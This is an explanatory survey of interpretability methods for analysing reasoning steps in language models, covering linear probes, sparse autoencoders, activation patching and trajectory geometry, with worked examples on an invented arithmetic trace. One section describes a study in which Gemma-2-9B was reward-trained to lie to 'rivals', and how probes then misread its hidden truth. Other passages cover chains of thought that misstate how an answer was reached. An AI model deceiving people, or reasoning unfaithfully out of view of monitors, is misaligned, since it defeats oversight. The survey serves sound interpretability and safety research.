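# Comparing interpretability signals for analysing reasoning steps in language models

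## What can be read from a model while it reasons

Many language models answer a hard question by first writing intermediate text, which researchers call the chain of thought. This text can be divided into reasoning steps, such as sentences, paragraphs or numbered items. While writing each step, the model also computes many internal vectors, called hidden states, which interpretability researchers use to try to explain its behaviour. Researchers now use four interpretability methods to analyse reasoning steps. Linear probes are simple classifiers that predict a property of a step, such as whether it is wrong, from a hidden state. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few recurring directions, or features. Attribution graphs estimate how features contribute to one another and to an output on a single prompt. Trajectory geometry measures the path that hidden states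 take. Each method produces a signal, which is a quantity that researchers compute from the model's internals and use to draw conclusions about a step.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a chain of thought can look persuasive and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer, so reading the text is not a safe substitute for reading its hidden states. But reading hidden states requires access to the model's weights, and companies that sell closed models often show only summaries of the reasoning. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current systems.

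### How a transformer writes a chain of thought

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay out in a form that suits interpretability. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,560 numbers in the model Qwen3.5-4B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: for each token it computes weights over the text so far and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at layer ℓ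 is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention block has made its addition. The running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each block put into it.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The chain of thought is therefore both the model's output and an input to its later steps. If the model writes "24" in one step, attention can use that 24 in every later step. But attention works on earlier hidden states, which can also hold information that never appears in the text. The final answer may depend on the written steps, on this unwritten information, or on both.

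In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers. The average trace had 4,208 tokens in 144 sentences, and so about 200,000 hidden states, one per token per layer. Most methods for finding circuits (parts of a network that jointly produce a behaviour) explain one generated token at a time, as Barez and colleagues point out. Anyone analysing a whole step first has to decide which tokens belong to it and which vectors to keep.

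### Where a step begins and ends

There is no agreed definition of a step. Bogdan and colleagues split traces into sentences, arguing that single tokens are too small to be coherent and a paragraph may mix several steps. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) split at blank lines in *TRACES* and note that definitions vary with the model, the problem and the research goal. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) also split at blank lines, but then merge neighbouring blocks until every step has at least 400 tokens. Sentences in the *Thought Anchors* traces average about 29 tokens, so a 400-token step would contain about fourteen of them.

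Other studies divide the reasoning by its content or through the prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, join paragraphs into one chunk until a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marks a new approach, then merge further so that each chunk contains one intermediate answer. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, instruct Llama 3.1 8B to open each step with the word "Step". Even without this instruction, the instruction-tuned version of the model still used that format in 64.5% of its answers to school mathematics problems. The other answers used paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or one undivided block.

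How a trace is split into steps changes what a result means. If the trace has ten long chunks, a method has a one-in-ten chance of picking the faulty one by luck. If it has 144 sentences, that chance falls to 1 in 144, and a correct pick locates the error much more precisely.

### Which vector stands for a step

A sentence of thirty tokens has thirty hidden states at every layer, but most methods use only one. The most common shortcut is to take the last. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the final layer's state at the last token of a chunk. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the state at the line break that ends a step, and train a sparse autoencoder only on those states. Sun and colleagues use the state at the token just before the next "Step" marker.

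Instead of reading only the last token of a step, one can average over the step's tokens. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) compared the two methods for finding the faulty step in failed runs of AI agents. With hidden states from Qwen3.5-9B, averaging found the faulty step in 39.15% of cases on one test set, against 29.10% for the last token. On another set, the two tied at 21.01%. The paper's explanation for the difference is that the last state "mostly reflects what comes next".

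A middle course is to average over tokens but give later ones more weight. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this within each sentence to detect sentences with false or unsupported content. It measured performance by AUROC, the standard measure in this field, which is the chance that the detector gives a random bad sentence a higher score than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score good sentences higher than bad ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weighted average reached 0.878, against 0.823 for a plain average over everything written so far. That gain combines the effects of the narrower span and the weighting.

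The position a probe reads from matters most when the probe is used to predict the model's answer. A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from a hidden state, whether or not the model uses it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles with several named candidates and read the hidden state just before the model first wrote the name of a wrong one. They trained one probe on these states to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer. The next-name probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance 23.4%), and the final-answer probe 22.1% (chance 18.6%). A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the next word. But with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, and a probe that read every token so far, the final answer was the easier of the two to decode. The model, task, positions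 and probe all changed together, so Han and colleagues do not say what reversed the order.

Another problem with states from the end of a trace is that they may simply copy the reasoning the model has just written. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe for the model's decision had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, no better than a text-only baseline. Its AUROC jumped to 0.976 at the end.

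### A small example

One invented trace serves as the example for all four signals. The problem reads: "Four boxes hold 6 pencils each. 5 pencils go missing. How many remain?" The model writes four steps and gets the last one wrong. One hidden state represents each step. All four hidden states come from the same layer, and each has three numbers instead of thousands. Together they form a trajectory across steps, while other studies follow hidden states across tokens or layers.

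| Step | Text | Hidden state | Step correct? | Final answer correct? | Behaviour | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 4 boxes with 6 pencils each. | (1,0,0) | yes | no | setting up | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 × 6 = 24. | (2,1,0) | yes | no | calculating | 2/4 |
| 3 | 5 go missing, so subtract 5 from 24. | (2,1,1) | yes | no | planning | 3/4 |
| 4 | 24 − 5 = 18, so 18 remain. | (4,1,1) | no | no | calculating | 4/4 |

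The last four columns are different targets for the same vectors. In studies, "reasoning quality" may refer to any of these targets or to a fifth, faithfulness, which nobody can determine by reading the text.

### Five targets

**Correctness of a step** is the most direct target and the hardest to label. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. In their pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact first wrong step. Some of any detector's apparent error will therefore be disagreement between annotators. Small changes in the wording of the question also change the labels. Lu and colleagues labelled each sentence twice, once for whether it introduced a falsehood and once for whether the reasoning up to that point had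 gone astray. In the Llama traces, the first label applied to 38.8% of sentences and the second to 59.0%.

**Correctness of the final answer** is easy to check, so many studies label every step in a trace as right or wrong based on its final answer. In the pencil example, this marks three sound steps as wrong. The opposite mistake is also common, especially on harder problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers on GSM8K's school problems, and in 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH's competition problems.

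Subhnil and colleagues also let the model continue many times from the same point to estimate its chance of still reaching a correct answer. This separates wrong traces that one step made unrecoverable from near misses, where a correct answer stayed within reach throughout. On Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on final answers tended to rate the unrecoverable traces as more likely to be correct than the near misses (AUROC 0.76). A second probe on the same hidden states, trained on continuations of incorrect traces, scored the unrecoverable traces lower more often than not (AUROC 0.40). The two probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so their different labels may not fully explain the opposite results.

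**Type of behaviour** describes what a step does, whether or not the step is correct. Bogdan and colleagues use eight categories, and Belkhiter and colleagues use thirteen. Even familiar terms such as backtracking are defined differently across schemes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reserves the term for a decision to change approach, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also separate it from reflection, the re-examination of earlier steps. *Thought Anchors* groups backtracking with expressions of confusion under a broader category, uncertainty management.

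**Progress** is how far along the trace a step lies. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divided traces into ten equal parts and found that linear probes could roughly predict which part a token came from, though less accurately on longer traces. Errors were rarer early in the traces that Lu and colleagues studied, so a signal that only tracks progress can appear to detect errors.

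**Faithfulness** is how well a written step matches the computation behind the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* defines a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of that computation, meaning a simplified account that gets the causes right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) sorts measures of faithfulness by scope. Some test whether the final answer depends on the reasoning as a whole, or whether the reasoning discloses what in the prompt influenced the answer. Others examine links between individual steps. A correct step can still be unfaithful. On the easier questions of the MMLU benchmark, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found the final answer decodable almost from the start, well before a monitor could identify it from the text, so the later steps may have little to do with how the model reached the answer, even if they are correct.

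### Changing a hidden state

Researchers usually test faithfulness by intervening on a model's run, and common interventions include ablation and steering. Ablation removes a feature or direction from the state h. For a direction w of length 1, the new state is h − w(w·h). With w = (0,0,1), step 3 of the pencil trace changes from (2,1,1) to (2,1,0). Steering adds a direction v to the state, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. With v = (0,0,1) and α = 2, step 1 changes from (1,0,0) to (1,0,2).

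Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another. In the usual setup, described in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025), the model answers one prompt correctly and a corrupted version wrongly, and researchers test whether copying a single state from the correct run into the corrupted one restores the correct answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) adapts this to reasoning steps. Qwen3-4B followed chains of facts about made-up words and wrote down each link. For each step, the researchers ran a second prompt with one fact altered, so that the step named a different word and implied a different final answer. They then copied the hidden states from the second run into the original run at the tokens of that step. At layer 8, the final answer switched to the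 predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position. Editing the written word instead switched the answer in 88.2% of cases, but this may overstate faithfulness because the model can reread the altered word.

### What each signal estimates

A probe and a patching experiment can study the same reasoning step but answer different questions. In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers first name their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. A probe's estimand is decodability, or how well a property can be predicted from the model's activations. How the output changes when someone alters that property is a separate estimand, and high probe accuracy does not establish it. In a pilot study of 186 claims from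 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret roughly half the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

The table applies their idea to the four signals. The row on geometry goes beyond the methods that they discuss.

| Signal | Question it answers | Estimand | What it leaves open |
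|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Can a linear function recover a labelled property of the step? | Decodability of that property on new traces | Whether the model uses the property |
| SAE features | Which few learned directions add up to this hidden state? | A sparse description that rebuilds the state with little error | Whether another dictionary would do as well, and whether a feature's name fits |
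| Attribution graph | Which active features contributed to this output on this prompt? | The contribution along each edge, within a simplified stand-in for the model | Whether the original model works the same way, here and on other prompts |
| Trajectory geometry | How far, and in what direction, does the hidden state move? | Distances and angles along a stated sequence of states | What the movement has to do with the reasoning |

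Only the probe needs labels from the outset. Researchers relate the other signals to a target later, and published scores can then look more comparable than they are. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on late-step movements and end states from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Lu and colleagues reached 0.878 on the same model with a probe, but they were detecting false or unsupported content in single sentences, and they used different questions. These scores therefore can't be used to rank geometry against probes. A fair comparison would test both on the same traces, split into the same steps, with the same target.

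## Linear probes: what a hidden state reveals about a step

A linear probe turns a hidden state into a prediction by taking one weighted sum. Researchers collect hidden states from many reasoning steps, label each step for some property, and fit the weights so that steps with the property get high scores and steps without it get low ones. The language model itself does not change. For a yes-or-no property, the probe is

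p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant called the bias. The function σ converts any score into a probability, and a score of 0 becomes 0.5. If the property has several classes, the probe has one set of weights for each class.

Training looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss, usually with a penalty on large weights:

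L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here N is the number of labelled steps, and y is 1 for a step with the property and 0 for a step without it. A confident wrong prediction adds far more to the loss than an uncertain wrong one. The penalty is a form of regularisation, and λ sets its strength. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, often as many as there are labelled steps, so an unpenalised probe can easily fit chance patterns in the training data.

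### A probe on the pencil trace

Suppose a probe trained on other traces has weights (1,−1,−1) and no bias, and is meant to give the probability that a step is correct.

| Step | Hidden state | Score | Probability of "correct" | Step correct? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0,0) | 1 | 0.73 | yes | 0.31 |
| 2 | (2,1,0) | 1 | 0.73 | yes | 0.31 |
| 3 | (2,1,1) | 0 | 0.50 | yes | 0.69 |
| 4 | (4,1,1) | 2 | 0.88 | no | 2.13 |

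Anyone looking for a sudden drop in probability would suspect step 3, which is correct. The probe gives the wrong step the highest probability of being correct, so the AUROC for correctness on this trace is 0. The average loss is 0.86, worse than the 0.69 from always guessing 0.5. If the researchers also trained on this trace, the first update would lower the first weight the most, because the first number in the hidden state is large at the step the probe got badly wrong.

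The same four scores do much better at ranking the two calculating steps, 2 and 4, above the other two, with an AUROC of 0.875 (a tie counts as half). A probe can therefore fail to detect the property it is named after and still track another real property of the steps.

### Choices that change the result

What a linear probe reveals about a step depends largely on the label it is trained to predict. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) labels each step of a school mathematics solution by the operation it contains, such as addition or multiplication, which a reader can check in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) labels a hidden state from a chain of thought by whether the model gives the right answer when that state is copied into a run in which it answers directly. This label can't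 be read from the text. Only 17% of the states from LLaMA 3.1 8B led to the right answer, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time. For this reason, the study reports AUROC instead of accuracy.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. Many train one probe per layer and compare them, but the best of forty probes will look good partly by luck unless researchers choose it on separate data. Subhnil and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24 of Qwen3 by checking how well probes there predicted whether the final answer was correct, then used the same layers to study the harder questions of where and why a trace failed.

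Hidden states from one trace share a problem, its numbers and much of its text. If some steps of a trace are in the training data and others are in the test data, a probe can score well by recognising the problem. The usual remedy is to keep all steps from a question on the same side of the split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four.

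Leakage between training and validation data can have little effect on a probe's results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) probed Gemma-2-9B-IT on altered reasoning steps and found that ignoring the grouping when splitting the data changed results by at most two percentage points. Subhnil and colleagues compared a split by problem with a split by trace, under which 97.6% of validation traces shared a problem with a training trace. The AUROC on the 4B model changed only from 0.814 to 0.817, but the leakage did affect a finer comparison, which tested whether the probe overlooked unrecoverable traces more often than near misses. They had decided beforehand that only a difference above 0.08 would count, and the difference was 0.085 when they split by trace and 0.037 when they split by problem.

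### Separating the state from the probe

A probe's good score may depend as much on what the probe computes as on what the hidden state contains. For example, the state for step 4 of the pencil trace might hold the numbers 24, 5 and 18 but nothing that marks the result as wrong. A large enough neural network trained on such states could learn to subtract, compare and report an error. Because the probe would be doing the checking, its success would not show whether the language model had done any. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Researchers prefer linear probes mainly because a weighted sum can compute little by itself.

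Hewitt and Liang use control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the representation. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only memorise the labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored only 0.1 points higher on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one.

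Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, a common regularisation method that randomly sets some values to zero during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

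However, control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the trained model with a random one, accuracy on the control task fell substantially.

For reasoning traces, a common control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this with models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. It reassigns the labels of a whole sequence at once, which breaks the link between states and labels but preserves any pattern by position. Shuffling each label separately would be a weaker control, because a probe that had learned only position would still beat it. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

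A probe should also beat a classifier that uses only the text. Subhnil and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe, a small transformer, on the hidden states of successive steps. It predicted the correctness of the final answer with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven text features, including the frequency of backtracking and the number and length of sentences, reached 0.78 on the 4B model's traces and 0.77 on the 8B model's. The probe's gain fell short of the 0.05 they had required before crediting it with using information in the hidden states. Still, adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the probe did capture something those features missed.

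### Whether an intermediate answer is right

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then go back and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the end of each attempt indicates if that attempt's answer is correct. They collected traces from QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on three mathematics datasets and one of logic puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted each intermediate answer and compared it with the correct one.

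Their probe was a two-layer MLP rather than a linear probe:

p = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They weighted the loss because most intermediate answers were correct on the easier datasets and would otherwise have dominated it. They also tried hidden layers of 0, 16 and 32 units, where 0 leaves an ordinary linear probe, and chose the smallest of the ten best-performing settings. The chosen probe was linear in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the smallest setting favours linear probes, but the result still suggests that a linear function can recover most of the information that the larger probes recover.

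On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes' AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K's school problems, 0.84 on the harder MATH set, 0.80 on AIME competition problems and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. Probes transferred unevenly between datasets. The MATH probe scored 0.83 on GSM8K but only 0.63 on the logic puzzles. On AIME it still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, rose from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28. A threshold chosen on one dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

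Some of the signal was present before the model gave its answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt and peaked at 79% at the end. However, accuracy overstates how well the probe distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, because 77% of the intermediate answers in the training data were correct.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to stop the 8B model. When they stopped at the first answer with a predicted probability above 0.85, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of attempts gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same length. They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't make full use of this information.

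The probe may instead detect the model's own assessment of its answer, which usually agrees with the truth. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined this possibility in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu recorded the hidden state at the end of each answer, then asked the model whether the answer was correct. Cases where the model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one help distinguish the two explanations.

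Lu subtracted the average state for wrong answers from the average for right ones, which gives a direction much like a probe's weights. If this direction tracked correctness, right answers that the model rejected should score higher than wrong answers it endorsed. But when Lu computed the direction on one subject and tested it on the other, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher in all eight combinations of model and subject (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874). Lu selected these conflicts deliberately, so they are little evidence of how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use, and the answers were much shorter than those of reasoning models. The result doesn't affect the early-stopping gains, but it weakens the case that a probe with a good AUROC has found a representation of correctness itself.

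### How far along a step is

Progress through a reasoning trace has an exact label, but a probe has an easy way to predict it. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* tests probes that predict which tenth of a trace a token came from, using traces from about 25,000 mathematics questions. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best probe on Qwen3-4B, at a middle layer, was right 35.9% of the time and was off by 1.1 tenths on average. Probes at early and late layers reached about 32%. Adding hidden states from the end of the question did not help.

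Accuracy fell to 21.2% on traces of more than 16,000 tokens, which the study calls out-of-domain because of their length, not their subject. With the smaller DeepScaleR-1.5B, accuracy at the middle layer fell from 30.7% to 13.1%, close to guessing.

One would expect that pattern if the probe partly measures how many tokens have gone by. Token 8,000 is at least halfway through any trace in the training data, but only a quarter of the way through a trace of 32,000 tokens. According to the study, its labels can reflect token position and expected length rather than progress in solving the problem.

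A step's position also explains much of the probes' apparent success in finding errors. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to locate the step at which a Qwen3-4B trace became unrecoverable. Its prediction was within two steps of the correct one in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always chose the same fraction of the trace's length. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of several probes did slightly better than the rule under one of two training schemes, so the hidden states may hold a little information beyond position.

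### When the model settles on an answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its final answer. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence pᵢ, the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

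i* = argmaxᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

They also labelled every sentence, using a confidence threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with all of it. A sentence is labelled "no guess" if confidence is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, it is a "final guess" if the forced answer matches the eventual one and a "mid-guess" if it does not. They dropped traces in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning.

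The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. A test on AIME problems checked whether the later text mattered less by altering 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the boundary, and in 61% when they came before it. The runs with numbers altered before the boundary also had the text after it removed, so the model had no later steps in which to recover, and the two figures are not perfectly matched.

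Cutting a trace after every sentence requires a separate run for each cut, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to predict the label from hidden states during a single run. The probe takes a learned weighted average over recent sentences, combines it with the current sentence's state and applies a ReLU. It is not strictly linear, although they describe the labels as linearly decodable. Late layers worked best. For every model, states from the last token of a sentence worked better than averages over its tokens, whereas in the study of failed agents averaging did at least as well.

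They trained the probes on half of the traces from the MATH-500 benchmark, with no question shared between training and test. On the test traces, the results were:

| Model | Detected at or shortly after the boundary | Fired too early | Fired exactly at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 27% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 62% | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 4% |

The probe is much better at detecting that a model has settled than at locating the sentence where it did so. Without further training, the probe achieved detection rates of 69% to 99% on three other datasets.

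The early-stopping results suggest that the probe detects more than progress through a trace, although final guesses do come late. Stopping when the probe fired preserved more accuracy than cutting every trace at a fixed fraction of its length. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. But the labels come from forced answers, so the probe predicts the answer the model would give if stopped at that point. The model might still have changed that answer if it had continued.

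### When two labels coincide

If two properties always agree in the training data, no amount of that data can settle which of them a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and built a game to show its effects. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained on those trials to find the truth is also a probe for the prescribed answer. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, and the probe's two scores must add up to one:

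AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then fitted a probe on the ally trials. On rival trials, the probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006 at the final layer, averaged over three training runs, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the true bit was still linearly decodable, although the first probe's result might have suggested that the model had learned to hide or discard it. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of separating the labels. Since the prompt stated the bit, the second probe may have been decoding a stored copy of it.

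Ordinary validation would not have caught the problem. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu gave the model different instructions to deceive rivals and compared two probes on one of the prompts. One probe was trained on that prompt's own ally trials and the other on a reference prompt. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the first probe had an AUROC for the truth of 0.080 and the second had 0.986.

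The game involves single-token answers, but the same confusion can arise in many ways with reasoning steps. In the pencil trace, the only wrong step is also the last one. A probe trained on many such traces could learn to detect last steps, and it would look like an excellent error detector until it was tested on an early mistake. The remedy is to include cases where the labels differ, such as early errors, correct final steps and wrong answers that the model endorses.

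### Present, but perhaps unused

A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the hidden state, but not whether the model uses it. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be in another layer, at another token or in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) describes a model that apparently doesn't use some of the information a probe can decode from it. The model is a small three-layer transformer that reasons through six internal vectors, or latent steps, instead of written text. In the simplest task, it had to compute an intermediate number from two inputs and then combine it with a third. A probe could recover the intermediate number at all six latent steps. Liang and Pan then changed one of the first two inputs and used activation patching to test which latent steps could restore the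 right answer. Patching the first step restored it about 80% of the time and patching the second about 70% in the earlier layers, but patching the later steps never did.

A separate test blocked the answer position's access to all but one latent step. Access to any one of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy, so the third and fourth could still carry usable information. The fifth and sixth had no clear effect in either test, although the intermediate number was decodable at both steps.

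In Jayabahu's game, too, the probe fitted on both allies and rivals decoded the truth perfectly, but adding its direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's hidden states made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version of Gemma that had only been told to deceive, the probe fitted only on allies decoded the truth less accurately, but steering with its direction had a larger effect. When the true bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 16% to 93% with that direction, compared with 37% to 52% with the direction from the probe fitted on both. Even the larger effect may only be a push towards answering "1", because Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial.

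## Sparse autoencoder features: naming the parts of a step

A linear probe can only find properties that researchers have labelled in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of features without labels. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and try to name it. If this works, they can break a reasoning step into recognisable parts, such as "subtraction" or "doubt about the last result". Researchers disagree about whether these names accurately describe the features.

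### How an SAE rewrites a hidden state

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the hidden state h into a list of activations z, and a decoder, which adds up the features in those amounts:

z = select(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column dᵢ of W_dec is the direction of one feature, zᵢ is its activation, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The selection rule is usually either ReLU, as in the two-layer probes, or TopK, which keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero.

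ReLU alone can leave thousands of features active, so training also penalises activation. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, with strength λ. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. A TopK encoder already limits the number of active features, so its loss can be the reconstruction error alone. Transcoders, which are used to build attribution graphs, have a similar form but predict the output of an MLP block instead of reconstructing their input.

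This example uses step 3 of the pencil trace, where the hidden state is (2,1,1), and a dictionary of four features. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and neither has biases.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Activation with TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,0,0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (0,1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| C | (0,0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| D | (0,1,1)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The two features with the highest scores rebuild the state exactly, because 2(1,0,0) + 1.41(0,1,1)/√2 = (2,1,1). ReLU with the same encoder would keep all four features and produce (2,2,2), because D repeats what B and C contribute. Training would have to adjust the encoder to avoid this double counting.

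Features A, B and C could also rebuild the state exactly, with activations of 2, 1 and 1. These add up to 4, compared with 3.41 for A and D, so the sparsity penalty is lower for A and D. The penalty also makes the activations too small. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when A and D have activations of 1.9 and 1.31, which give a reconstruction of (1.9, 0.93, 0.93) instead of (2, 1, 1). *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses TopK to avoid this shrinkage.

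The example also shows how a feature's name can mislead. With k = 2, feature B is active at step 2 but not at step 3, although the second number in the hidden state is 1 at both steps. At step 3, D accounts for that number instead. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent. Feature D is active only at steps 3 and 4, so these four steps support the names "subtraction", "the number 5" and "second half of the trace" equally well.

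### What reconstruction error leaves out

Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On average, 85 features were active per token, and together they explained 84.2% of the variance in the hidden states. The features do not capture the other 15.8%, so inspecting them cannot show what it represents.

A reconstruction can have a small error and still leave out something important. If an SAE rebuilt (2,1,1) as (2,1,0), it would lose only a sixth of the state's squared length, but step 3 would become identical to step 2. The error measures the size of the missing part, not its effect on the model's answer. A low error also cannot show that a dictionary is the right one, since A, B and C rebuild step 3 as accurately as A and D do.

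### Features that respond to reasoning words

Galichin and colleagues looked for reasoning features by starting from words. They compared word frequencies in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with those in reference solutions to the same problems, and picked ten words that signal hesitation, reflection or a change of approach. Their ReasonScore measures how strongly a feature concentrates on the text around these words:

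ReasonScoreᵢ = (share near the words) × Hᵢ^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

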